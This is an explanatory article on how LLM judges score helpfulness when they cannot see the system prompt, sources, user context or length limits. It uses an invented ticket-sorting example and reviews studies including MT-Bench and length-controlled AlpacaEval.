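# How LLM judges score helpfulness when they cannot see what the task required

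## What an LLM judge is shown, and what is usually left out

An LLM judge is a large language model that reads another model's answer and returns a score, a preference between two answers, or a list of faults. Developers use judges to compare models, label training data, and check the output of deployed systems. Many of these judgments are about helpfulness, which roughly means how well an answer serves the person who asked. Helpfulness scores also inform decisions about safety. For example, a team can score a chatbot with and without a safeguard to measure how much the safeguard reduces helpfulness.

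The answer being judged often had to follow instructions that the judge never sees. These are typically in the system prompt, where an operator (the business running the model) tells the model how to behave. Users normally don't see the system prompt either.

### From human raters to model judges

An open-ended answer, such as a travel post about Hawaii, is hard to grade by program because it can be good in many ways. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that a text shares with a reference text. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* that these metrics work badly for stories or instructional texts. They add that expert raters catch more but are expensive and sometimes inconsistent in their own scoring.

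The case for replacing human raters with LLM judges rests largely on *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and collected answers from six models. They then had 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answer was better. On the first-turn questions, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed 81% of the time. With ties included, these figures fall to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

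Researchers took this as a reason to use LLM judges. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,334 papers on text generation and found LLM judges in under 1% of them before 2023 and in 46% in 2025. Human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the period studied. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the LLM judge against human evaluators. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) also found a decline in human evaluation, using a different sample. At ACL, a leading conference in the field, 192 of 289 papers on long-form generation (66%) used human raters in 2023, compared with 351 of 806 (44%) in 2025.

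Agreement with humans is weaker evidence for a judge than it looks. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that it validates a judge only if the human ratings were themselves valid, and Mei and colleagues found that only about half of the papers they read included the guidelines given to raters. MT-Bench puts its requirements in the user's own words (for example, "Start every sentence with the letter A"), so the human voters and GPT-4 could both read them. When a requirement is hidden from both the human and the judge, they can agree perfectly and both be wrong, and an 85% agreement rate would not reveal the error.

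### Pairwise and pointwise judging

In pairwise judging, the judge receives a question and two answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The order of the answers can change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped them, its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. Their remedy was to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer won both times. Pairwise judging also scales poorly, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Ten models make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950.

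Pointwise judging scores one answer alone, often from 1 to 10. It takes little compute, but the scores are coarse. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of judges built mostly from sets of four candidate answers, found that judges scoring the candidates one by one often gave several of them the same score. Its scoring rule allows for these ties by giving half a point to a judge that ties the correct answer with one other.

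### The MT-Bench template

Gu and colleagues write the whole procedure as

$$E \leftarrow P_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

where $x$ is the thing under evaluation, $C$ is the context that accompanies it (usually a prompt template, sometimes the earlier dialogue), $\oplus$ joins the two, and $E$ is the verdict that the model $P_{LLM}$ generates from them. Nothing in the formula restricts $C$. An evaluator could put the system prompt there, or a policy manual. In practice people mostly fill $C$ from a template, and the templates descend from the ones that Zheng and colleagues published with MT-Bench in 2023.

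The pairwise version opens with a block of instructions. The judge is to be impartial and to choose the assistant that "follows the user's instructions and answers the user's question better". It should consider six factors: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It should compare the answers, explain itself briefly, and ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. Then it must end with a fixed code for A, B or a tie. After the instructions come three slots:

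1. the user's question
2. assistant A's answer
3. assistant B's answer

The pointwise version has two slots, for the question and the answer. It keeps the six factors, uses a 1-to-10 rating scale, and omits the warnings about order, length and names.

The six factors have no definitions, so the judge has to supply its own. Depth and level of detail both favour answers that contain more. None of the six covers keeping to a format. The wording mentions only the user's instructions, not an operator's. The warning about length was meant to stop judges rewarding padding, but when an answer had to fit a length limit, following the warning means disregarding that limit.

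Zheng and colleagues also published variants. In one, the judge solves the question itself before grading. Another has a slot for a reference answer, known to be acceptable, for the judge to compare against. A third handles two-turn conversations. The researchers first split each conversation over two prompts, and GPT-4 had trouble finding the earlier answer that the second question referred to. Showing the whole conversation in one prompt largely fixed this. The first systematic study therefore already showed that a judge needs enough context, but even its full-conversation prompt begins with the user's first question and has no slot for a system prompt.

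The variants also have no slot for a required format, a source document or a safety policy. The judge is shown these only if the user typed them into the question. Zheng and colleagues conceded that their work "largely neglects safety" and expected others to adapt the default prompt.

### An invented example: sorting customer messages

Later sections return to the following invented case. A software company uses a language model to sort incoming customer messages. The system prompt tells the model to read each message and output only one of three words: BILLING, TECHNICAL or OTHER. A program reads that word and forwards the message to the right team. A customer writes: "I was charged twice this month. Can I get the second payment back?"

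One model outputs BILLING. Another outputs this, which is 120 words long:

> I'm sorry about the double charge. That must be frustrating. Duplicate payments usually happen when a bank retries a card after a slow connection, and the second one often disappears within three to five working days. If it is still on your statement after that, our billing team will refund it straight away once you send us the date and amount of both charges and the last four digits of your card. In the meantime, you can check your payment history under Account, then Invoices. Your subscription stays active.

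The one-word output is correct, and the friendly reply fails because the program stops with an error when it gets a paragraph instead of one of three words. The customer never sees the reply, and nobody receives the message.

If a judge sees only the customer's message with these outputs, BILLING does poorly on the six factors. It is just about relevant, and accurate as far as it goes, but it has no depth, creativity or detail and does nothing about the refund. The reply apologises, explains a likely cause and offers a next step. The template's criteria therefore favour the reply in a pairwise comparison and justify a very low pointwise score for BILLING. Scored pointwise over a thousand messages, a sorter that never makes an error would appear almost useless. These judgements would be sensible if the task were to answer the customer, but the task was classification, which the judge's prompt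 did not mention.

Adding the system prompt to the judge's input should reverse the ranking, although a judge may receive a requirement and still not apply it.

### The parts of a task specification

A task specification is everything that an answer had to respect. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) use a similar notion, the "world" of a task, and observe that standard judge templates have no place for the system prompt or policy behind an answer. Dividing the specification into five parts is useful because a judge can be shown some parts but not others.

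| Part | What it fixes | In the ticket example | Slot in the MT-Bench template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | What the user asked for | The message about the double charge | Yes, the question |
| Output specification | Format, length, permitted labels, required fields | One of three words and nothing else | None |
| Source material | The documents or facts from which the answer must come | None for the label; billing records for a reply | None |
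| User's circumstances | Who is asking, and for what purpose | No effect on the label | None |
| Safety policy | Which requests or answers count as unsafe in this deployment | Perhaps a rule against asking for card digits | None |

The table leaves out the system prompt because it is a place to put requirements, and it can contain several of the listed parts at once. In the ticket example, it contains the output specification. Another operator's system prompt might also include a safety policy and a page of product facts, and a judge that couldn't see it would lack three parts of the specification.

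A judge can miss an error when it isn't shown the source. Kumar and colleagues give an example from RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which human annotators have marked the errors. Someone wanted to know how much it typically costs to build a second storey onto a home. After retrieving three passages, the system replied that they gave no way to work out a figure. A judge that read only this answer found nothing wrong in three separate runs, understandably, since declining to guess looks like good behaviour. When it was also shown the passages, the same judge flagged the answer because one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The friendly reply in the ticket example is also impossible to check without a source. Its explanation of the double charge and its directions to the invoice page may be entirely made up, and a judge couldn't tell from the customer's message.

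*Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) compared verdicts on vague questions with and without context about the user's situation. With the context, evaluators cited surface features such as style, tone and length less often to justify their choices, and cited content more often. This suggests that evaluators rely on surface features partly because they lack information, though the effect may depend on which part of the specification is missing.

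Here, a blind judge is one that lacks a stated part of the task specification, and an informed judge is the same judge with that part supplied. It matters which part is missing, because Kumar and colleagues use "blind" both for a judge that sees a question but not the source knowledge and, in some experiments on instruction following, for a judge that sees a response without any of the instructions behind it. They list the differences, but a reader who sees only the word could easily mistake a result about one for a result about the other. When a judge lists faults, any fault it reports in correct or compliant text is a false positive. An example would be a complaint about the brevity of BILLING from a judge that lacked the output specification.

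A judge's prompt often also includes a rubric or a reference answer, and both are easy to confuse with the specification. A rubric is a set of written criteria for what earns each score; the six MT-Bench factors are a very basic one. A reference answer is an example of an acceptable result. Both are meant to help the judge, and the answering model usually doesn't see them. Failing to follow them is therefore not the model's fault, unlike ignoring its system prompt.

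A rubric or reference answer can still give the judge part of the specification. In the ticket example, a rubric line that gives full marks only to one of the three permitted words would fix the problem. A reference answer of BILLING would also help, but less reliably, because the judge could read it as the gist of a good answer and accept a longer reply that also mentions billing. Experiments are needed to measure how much worse judges do without these aids.

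### What newer templates change

Some recent templates are almost the same as MT-Bench's. The main prompt in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) repeats the MT-Bench pairwise prompt nearly word for word. The base prompt in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) is pointwise and lists the same six factors, with slots for only the query and the response. A variant adds one criterion to the list, where an evaluator could state a requirement.

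Other judge prompts are worded more strictly. The one in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) says an output should contain neither more nor less than the user's instruction asks for. This rule would correctly penalize chatty replies if the instruction slot held the company's system prompt. If the slot holds only the customer's message, BILLING contains far less than the customer asked for, and the rule counts against the correct answer. *EnGRICH* (2026) includes a prompt from Arena-Hard, another benchmark with pairwise judging, which adds concision to the criteria but also has the judge write its own answer before it judges the other two. Given only the customer's message, the judge would presumably write a polite support email and then mark BILLING down for not resembling it.

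Changing what the judge receives is a more direct fix, and evaluation software now allows it. *Model Grading*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework Inspect, describes a default grader that receives the question, the answer, grading instructions and a criterion. The evaluator can set a different criterion for each test item, such as "The answer must be exactly BILLING". By default, the question includes only the test item's original input, but an option called include_history adds the full chat history, and a custom template can add any other field stored with the item. An evaluator can therefore give the grader the system prompt, but must remember to do so.

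The Task Adherence evaluator in Microsoft's *Agent evaluators* is a judge built specifically to check whether an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) followed the operator's rules, procedures and policy constraints, "based on its system message and prior steps". But it requires only a query and a response, which can both be plain strings, and the system message is optional. If someone supplies only the customer's message and the response BILLING, the judge has no rules to check the response against.

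## Why a judge cannot recover a hidden requirement, and what it uses instead

The message about the double charge doesn't show whether the software company wanted a label or a reply, but a judge that sees only that message will still return a score. A better judge would lack the same information, so whether its score was right would depend partly on how well it guessed.

### The sufficiency condition

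Kumar and colleagues put the logical part into a short formula. They write $w$ for the task specification (their "world") and $y$ for an output. Then $a(y, w)$ stands for whether $y$ is acceptable under $w$. A judge usually receives only a reduced view of $w$, written $h(w)$, and that view is adequate when

$$h(w) = h(w') \;\Rightarrow\; a(y, w) = a(y, w') \quad \text{for every } y.$$

A judge can be right every time only if, whenever two specifications look the same to it, every possible output deserves the same verdict under both. Otherwise, some output is acceptable under one specification and unacceptable under the other. The judge sees the same input in both cases, so its verdict must be wrong in one of them.

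In the ticket example, let $w_1$ be the system prompt in which the company asks for one of three labels. Suppose a second company uses a model to answer its customers, and in its system prompt $w_2$ it asks for a courteous reply that helps with the problem. Both companies receive the same message about a double charge.

| Output | Under $w_1$ (sort the message) | Under $w_2$ (answer the customer) |
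|---|---|---|
| BILLING | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| The friendly reply | Unacceptable | Acceptable |

A judge that cannot see the system prompt sees the same customer message and output at both companies, so $h(w_1) = h(w_2)$ and the condition fails. If the judge accepts BILLING with probability $q$, it is right with probability $q$ at the first company and $1 - q$ at the second. These add up to 1 for any $q$, so over an equal mix of the two companies the judge is right half the time. If a share $p$ of the cases comes from the sorting company, the judge does best by always assuming the case comes from the more common company, and it is then right in a share $\max(p, 1 - p)$ of cases.

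Letting the judge reason for longer or taking a majority vote over several runs doesn't raise this limit, because the input stays the same. Kumar and colleagues cite the data-processing inequality, a result from information theory that processing a signal cannot add information about its source.

However, the judge only needs to see what could change its verdict. If two system prompts differ only in the company's name, every output gets the same verdict under both, so the judge doesn't need the name. It may need the definitions of the labels. If the prompt also said that refund requests go under OTHER, BILLING would be the wrong label for this customer, and a judge that saw only the list of permitted words couldn't tell.

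An output can also reveal what the task required. Support chatbots hardly ever answer with a single word in capitals, so among the cases where a judge sees BILLING, $p$ is probably close to 1, and a clever judge could work that out. The friendly reply contains no such clue, because it would look the same whether it came from a support chatbot doing its job or a sorter ignoring its instructions. A blind judge therefore tends to have less evidence of a format requirement when the output violates it than when the output complies.

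The condition comes from a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby about regulators, devices such as thermostats that hold some quantity steady. Kumar and colleagues concede that the theorem is about making outcomes predictable, not making them good. Four of the predictions they drew from the theory used quantities from information theory to forecast results question by question. All four failed, with rank correlations between −0.10 and +0.02 when the required minimum was 0.15. So the condition identifies cases where some error is unavoidable, but only experiments can show how often judges go wrong.

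### The same judge with and without the source

For their main experiments, Kumar and colleagues had the same judge read every item twice, once without part of the specification (blind) and once with it (informed). The model, the sampling settings, the instructions, the list of fault types and every other byte of the prompt stayed the same. Human annotators had already marked the errors in most of these public datasets, which gave the researchers correct verdicts to compare against. In the results below, the part withheld from the blind judge is the source material.

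Their score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items that the judge flags and the share of sound items that it leaves alone. A judge that flags everything scores 0.5, as does one that flags nothing or flips a coin. FRANK, a dataset of news summaries, shows why this measure is needed. A blind judge flagged 93% of the sentences that contained errors, but it left only 20% of the correct ones alone, so its balanced accuracy was (0.93 + 0.20) / 2, or about 0.565. With the article in its prompt, the judge found slightly fewer of the errors but flagged only 31% of the correct sentences, down from 80%, and reached 0.769.

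The comparison of judges used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark in which people have labelled whether a document supports a claim. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and from 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The lowest score with the document was therefore almost 0.19 higher than the best score without it, while changing the judge moved the score without the document by at most 0.022.

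Part of this is unsurprising, since nobody can tell whether a document supports a claim without reading it. The more useful finding is that blind judges rejected 43% of the supported claims, compared with 15% when judges had the document. The pattern was similar on RAGTruth, where the three blind judges flagged 73–80% of the text in answers that contained no errors, while the informed judges flagged 25–57%. A team could easily mistake a blind judge's long list of complaints for thoroughness.

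It is less clear that seeing the source helps a judge find more errors. On 400 RAGTruth answers, the share of marked errors the judge found rose from 65% to 91% with the source, under a generous rule for matching its complaints to the annotators' marks. Under a strict rule based on quoted text, the share fell from 95% to 92%. The generous rule is probably more accurate, because the strict rule credits a judge without the source for quoting a faulty passage even when its complaint is about something else. But the size of the gain depends on which rule is used, and no human checked the matches.

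The sufficiency condition also implies that the source should matter most for errors that depend on it. Before scoring 49 kinds of error, Kumar and colleagues sorted them by where the evidence for each one lies. Adding the source raised the share of errors found by 21 points on average when the evidence was entirely outside the output, but lowered it by 10 points when the evidence was entirely inside, as with a grammar mistake. Most of that drop came from two sets of translations out of English. There was also little gain on long documents (0.689 to 0.700), apparently because the judge couldn't use the material it had.

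These results deserve somewhat less weight for several reasons. All three researchers work at one company, Hosho, and they logged their predictions in a private repository with no outside timestamp, so readers can't verify that the predictions came first. Of the 83 clauses in those predictions, two were never tested, 32 met the bar set for them, and 50 went in the predicted direction. The gap between blind and informed judges was one of the predictions that held, and the LLM-AggreFact version of it doesn't depend on a matching rule. The flat line across three judges is weaker evidence, because two of the three are from the same price tier and Kumar and colleagues call the result a plateau over a narrow range. It remains unclear how well a much stronger blind judge could do.

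### Prior beliefs, lookalikes and general taste

Blind judges did score a little above 0.5, and their own knowledge of the world may be part of the reason. With that knowledge, a judge can catch a wrong answer about the capital of Australia without a source. But the same knowledge can lead to errors when it is unreliable. On HaluEval, a dataset of correct and made-up answers, Kumar and colleagues expected a judge without the source to do better if it was given the question. Instead it did worse, flagging 54% of the correct answers when it had the question and 20% when it had the answer alone. They attribute this to the judge forming its own answer to the question and marking down whatever differs from it. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is only plausible.

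A judge can sometimes recover missing material from what remains. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) tested judges that score the recorded steps of AI agents. It replaced all the raw tool outputs with a placeholder, leaving only the agent's own account of its work. The main judge became no worse at telling runs apart (the change was +0.023, with an interval from −0.030 to +0.079), but a smaller judge with 14 billion parameters lost 0.047. The agent's account presumably repeated most of what the tools had returned, and that was enough for the stronger judge. This is consistent with the sufficiency condition because the information still reached the judge, but the judge was relying on the agent's own report.

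In other cases the judge relies on surface resemblance. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked judges to check whether an answer cited a document that was still in force. The documents were RFCs, the numbered texts that define internet standards, which are often replaced by newer RFCs. The judges saw the title, date and abstract of both the older and the newer RFC, but the researchers had removed any sentence that mentioned the replacement. The judges still caught most of the outdated citations, apparently by treating a close likeness between two documents as a sign that one had replaced the other. Some newer RFCs only update an older one and leave it in force. Whenever a judge wrongly reported such an update as a replacement, the two titles were nearly identical.

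This is a good guess, because a replacement usually repeats the title and much of the abstract. The judges ran into trouble when Shah and colleagues gave them an official-looking record of replacements with half the entries deleted. Where an entry was missing, the old document appeared as "in force". The table shows how many of the 24 affected errors each judge caught.

| Judge | Both texts, no record | Both texts and the incomplete record |
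|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Part of a specification can be worse than none, at least when it looks complete. When warned that the record might omit replacements, the first three judges again caught most of the errors they had started missing, but they also raised false alarms on updates again. Gemma caught at most 5 of the 13 it had started missing. Rewording the entry to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't help. The evidence comes from one collection of documents and 24 errors, although the drop recurred when the researchers deleted a different random half. In a judge prompt, the nearest equivalent is a system prompt that someone pasted in without its later amendments.

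When the hidden requirement is a person's taste, judges rely on what people generally like. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of answers in which one met a particular user's criteria and the other avoided them. They tested reward models, which score answers so that other models can learn from the scores, without giving them any information about the user. The best, Gemini-3-Flash, chose the right answer in 72–76% of pairs, depending on the subject, compared with 50% for guessing. Ma and colleagues attribute this accuracy to an overlap between personal criteria and "universal preference heuristics".

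Part of this may have a simpler explanation. Human raters gave the rejected answers 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness and the preferred ones 4.9 to 5.0. This gap is much smaller than the one on the personal criteria (about 1.5 against 4.9), but it always favours the preferred answers, so a judge that could recognise generally better answers would do better than chance even without any information about the user. Judges still got about a quarter of the pairs wrong. Standard reward models train on questions and answers alone, and adding the user's raw history to the input made their judgements worse.

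### When only the judge learns who is asking

*Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) is the most direct study of what happens when a judge gets the missing information about a user. Its models are old, but it separates two effects that most later work does not.

The researchers started with 3,580 queries from five datasets, including MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. Three language models agreed that 1,881 of these needed more context. For each of those, a model wrote about nine follow-up questions with possible answers. For example, the context for "Is coffee good for you?" might be that the user has hypertension. The context could also specify a length, a format or a level of detail, so it mixed the user's circumstances with parts of an output specification.

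In the first of three conditions, neither the answering models nor the evaluators had the context. In the second, only the evaluators had it, and in the third, both did. The answers are the same in the first two conditions, so any difference between their results must come from the evaluation. Each comparison had five model judges, none of them a contestant, and three human evaluators per query. The table gives the win rates for each pair, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

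| Pair | Model judges, no context | Model judges, with context | Humans, no context | Humans, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / Gemini-1.5-Flash | 39.1 / 53.0 | 53.7 / 46.0 | 40.2 / 48.8 | 40.9 / 50.5 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet / Llama-3.1-405B | 47.4 / 47.1 | 44.9 / 54.6 | 58.8 / 37.5 | 45.9 / 36.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B / Jamba-1.5-Large | 55.2 / 39.2 | 46.7 / 52.9 | 38.8 / 54.1 | 36.7 / 50.0 |

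The model judges changed their favourite in all three pairs, though Claude's initial lead over Llama was negligible. The human evaluators kept the same favourites in the first two conditions. Their preferences barely moved for GPT-4o and Gemini, while Claude lost 13 points, nearly all to ties. People switched from Gemini to GPT-4o, by 52.8% to 33.0%, only in the third condition, when the answering models also had the context.

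*Contextualized Evaluations* attributes the difference to model judges checking each detail stated in the context and turning a small advantage into a win. Consistent with this, their ties between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 7.9% to 0.3%. But ties can't account for the whole change, because GPT-4o would still have trailed by about 47 to 53 if it had won all of them. Some judgements must therefore have switched from Gemini to GPT-4o. The human evaluators also had to check every detail before voting, yet their preference hardly changed. The human figures come from at most 100 queries per pair, however, so a shift of several points could have gone undetected.

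The experiment can't settle whether the informed verdict is correct. The sufficiency condition guarantees that a blind judge is sometimes wrong about queries like these, but not that a judge with nine extra facts will weigh them as the user would. A judge that gives a user's hypertension the same weight as a mild preference for bullet points gets the answer wrong despite having the information.

When only the evaluators saw the context, the average share of model judges who sided with the majority rose by 8 to 11 points, for instance from 68.0% to 78.3% for GPT-4o and Gemini. Human agreement rose by 3 to 5 points, which was not statistically significant. Agreement would rise if evaluators without context each imagine a different user, but it would also rise if the model judges all checked responses against the same list.

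When evaluators had context, the share of their explanations that cited surface features fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, as classified by GPT-4o. Some of that fall results from how the categories were defined, because "context adherence" counted as a content reason and evaluators without context couldn't give it. The direction is believable, but the figure probably overstates how much the evaluators' attention to style changed.

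### From invented users to real ones

Language models invented the users in this experiment, which limits what it can show. The researchers had 251 people check the contexts for a sample of 154 queries. Majorities judged about 76% of the follow-up questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic. These ratings show that the contexts were plausible, but they don't measure how often people who ask whether coffee is good for them have hypertension, and the new win rates depend on such frequencies. The flip from Gemini to GPT-4o is therefore good evidence that the verdict depends on the context, but it doesn't reliably show which model real users would prefer.

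A later paper, *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026), makes the first point more forcefully. Its judges compared solutions to standard coding problems, using a profile of the programmer they were judging for. On the original problems, GPT-5.1's win rate over the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B was 0.03 when the profile described a beginner, 0.01 for an intermediate programmer, 0.08 for a researcher and 0.91 for an advanced programmer. Rewriting the problems to suit each programmer, which also gave the answering models a hint of who was asking, narrowed the range to 0.43–0.77. These users are also invented, and the usual panel of judges included both models being compared. The swing from 0.01 to 0.91 may reflect how literally judges take a profile as much as what programmers want.

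In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and money. The questions were inspired by Reddit posts and included no personal details. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A judge scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a particular client. For highly vulnerable clients, the typical score dropped from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For clients with low vulnerability, it stayed at 5 or rose to 6.

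The blind score was thus about right for some users and far too generous for others. Kempermann and colleagues describe it as the score for an implicit "average user". This fallback explains why a blind judge can look well calibrated on average and still be unsafe to rely on for the people most at risk. The researchers did not validate their judge against human experts, and they call the study exploratory.

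Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, largely answer the objection about invented users. They collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. From these they took 5,657 health conversations from users who had already revealed something relevant about themselves. One model extracted a profile from each user's earlier conversations. Another, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored the safety of the answers with and without that profile, on the scale that Kempermann and colleagues used. A score of 3 or below counted as high-risk.

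When the judge saw the user's profile, the share of conversations rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points in every country. In India, it went from 29.3% to 44.4%. About one in four conversations rated low-risk without the profile became high-risk, while only 6–10% of the high-risk ones became low-risk. Fitness coaching changed the most, from 28–38% high-risk without profiles to 55–68% with them. Advice about fasting or heavy lifting is harmless to most people, so without the profile the judge has no basis for rating it high-risk for a user with an ulcer or a recent operation.

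Random variation between two runs of the judge would move some conversations across the line, but not three times as many down as up, which is what happened. A harder problem is that only the second prompt asked whether the answer was safe for this specific user, and that question may itself encourage a judge to look for dangers. The researchers checked the high-risk ratings from the blind run by reading a sample, but an LLM judge produced all the scores, and nobody observed whether anyone came to harm. The users were a convenience sample, so the rates don't describe whole countries.

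In the ticket example, the sorting model had the system prompt, so a judge with the same prompt is checking whether the model followed its instructions. Kempermann and colleagues' first study, by contrast, scored answers against facts that the answering models never received. Its scores measure how well an answer happens to suit a person, and a low score is not necessarily the model's fault. The ChatGPT study falls in between, because users had usually disclosed the relevant fact in the same conversation or an earlier one, but ChatGPT may not always have had access to the earlier ones. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model followed its instructions should give the judge what the model had, and not much more.

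### Agreement among judges that lack the same information

Two judges that fill the same gap with the same guess will agree with each other, and so will a judge and a human rater who do this. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found a pattern like this. They used seven benchmarks with human ratings to compare three LLM judges with two classifiers that choose among permitted answers without writing any text. The human raters had followed each benchmark's own instructions, while on graded scales the judges used criteria that the researchers had rewritten.

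On all seven sets of graded ratings, the judges agreed more with each other than with the human raters. For HelpSteer2, a collection of rated assistant replies, agreement between judges was 0.66 and agreement with the human labels was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On six of the seven sets, one of the classifiers and all three LLM judges gave lower ratings on average than the human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that unstated rating conventions could produce this, for instance if raters shared an understanding of what deserves a 4 that was missing from the written criteria. Noise in the human labels could also explain the weak agreement. When the same classifier was confidently wrong, the LLM judges repeated its error 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated those errors.

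Human labels are a better check, but only if they allow for the missing information. Two raters who imagine different users can give different scores and both be right. The standard procedure merges their ratings into a single label, treats it as correct, and picks the judge that matches it best. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compared this with a procedure that accepts several ratings as correct, and found that the standard procedure selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the other procedure's choice.

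## How length preference misleads a judge that does not know the required length

Many LLM judges and human raters assume that longer answers are better. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 answer the same 805 everyday instructions at several lengths. GPT-4 then compared each version with its own ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words. Answers of about 146 words won 21% of these comparisons, and answers of about 708 words won 71%. The win rate fell to 67% at about 913 words.

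As a judge, GPT-4 could spot crude padding. When Hu and colleagues pasted the same answer three times over, the result won less than half of its comparisons against the original, and so did answers that GPT-4 had filled with broad, unrelated detail. The researchers conclude that length matters mainly because longer answers usually contain more information. But a judge that sees only the question and the answer can't tell whether the task had any room for extra detail that was accurate and relevant.

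### When a longer answer is better

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) gives the example of a user who types "Give me information about Coco Gauff", the tennis player. The right answer could be a few sentences or several pages, depending on details the request leaves out, such as whether a voice assistant will read it aloud or the user is at a laptop. An operator might limit answers to 50 words or want a full briefing, and a judge that sees only the request can't tell which is required.

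Whether a preference for length is an error therefore depends on what the task required. The ticket task required one word, so any preference for a fuller output misleads the judge. For the briefing, the same preference leads the judge to the right verdict.

It can be hard to tell which case applies, as one experiment shows. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked four models to summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* in at most a tenth of each article's length. Four judges then saw the article and two summaries, but not the word limit. The longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons that had a winner.

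This apparent bias often favoured the better summary by the standard of Zarei and colleagues, who counted a summary as on target only if its length was within 10% of the limit. Most first drafts were too short, and one model's typical draft used only 23% of its allowance. However, the summarising models had been told "at most", and a very short summary meets that requirement. The judges saw neither version of the requirement. When the researchers made the models revise their drafts to within 10% of the limit, the longer summary's share of wins fell to about 57%.

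### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known correction for length comes from AlpacaEval, the benchmark that supplied the 805 instructions above. For each instruction, the model under test and a baseline model (GPT-4 Turbo) write an answer, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. A developer could raise the win rate by adding one line to the prompt. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that telling GPT-4 Turbo to answer "with as much detail as possible" raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%, while telling it to be concise lowered the win rate to 22.9%.

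They set out to estimate what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's. To do this, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts:

$$q(y=1) = \text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\Big(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b))}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

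Here $y=1$ means the judge, given instruction $x$, prefers the answer $z_m$ from the tested model $m$ to the answer $z_b$ from the baseline $b$. The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-t})$, turns any number $t$ into a probability.

- **The model term** is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline, whatever the instruction or the length.
- **The length term** starts from the difference in length and divides it by the standard deviation of such differences. The tanh function then squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1, so a further hundred words count for less once an answer is already much longer. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly the verdicts for this pair of models follow length.
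- **The instruction term** allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. The difficulty of instruction $x$ is $\gamma_x$, and the $\psi$ coefficients set how much it affects each model's chances.

Dubois and colleagues estimated the difficulties once, from all the models on the leaderboard together. They then fitted the other coefficients separately for each model, so that a new entry would not change old scores. To get the corrected win rate, they set the two lengths equal. Since $\tanh(0) = 0$, the length term disappears:

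$$\text{winrate}^{LC}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{logistic}(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_x$ stands for the average over all the instructions.

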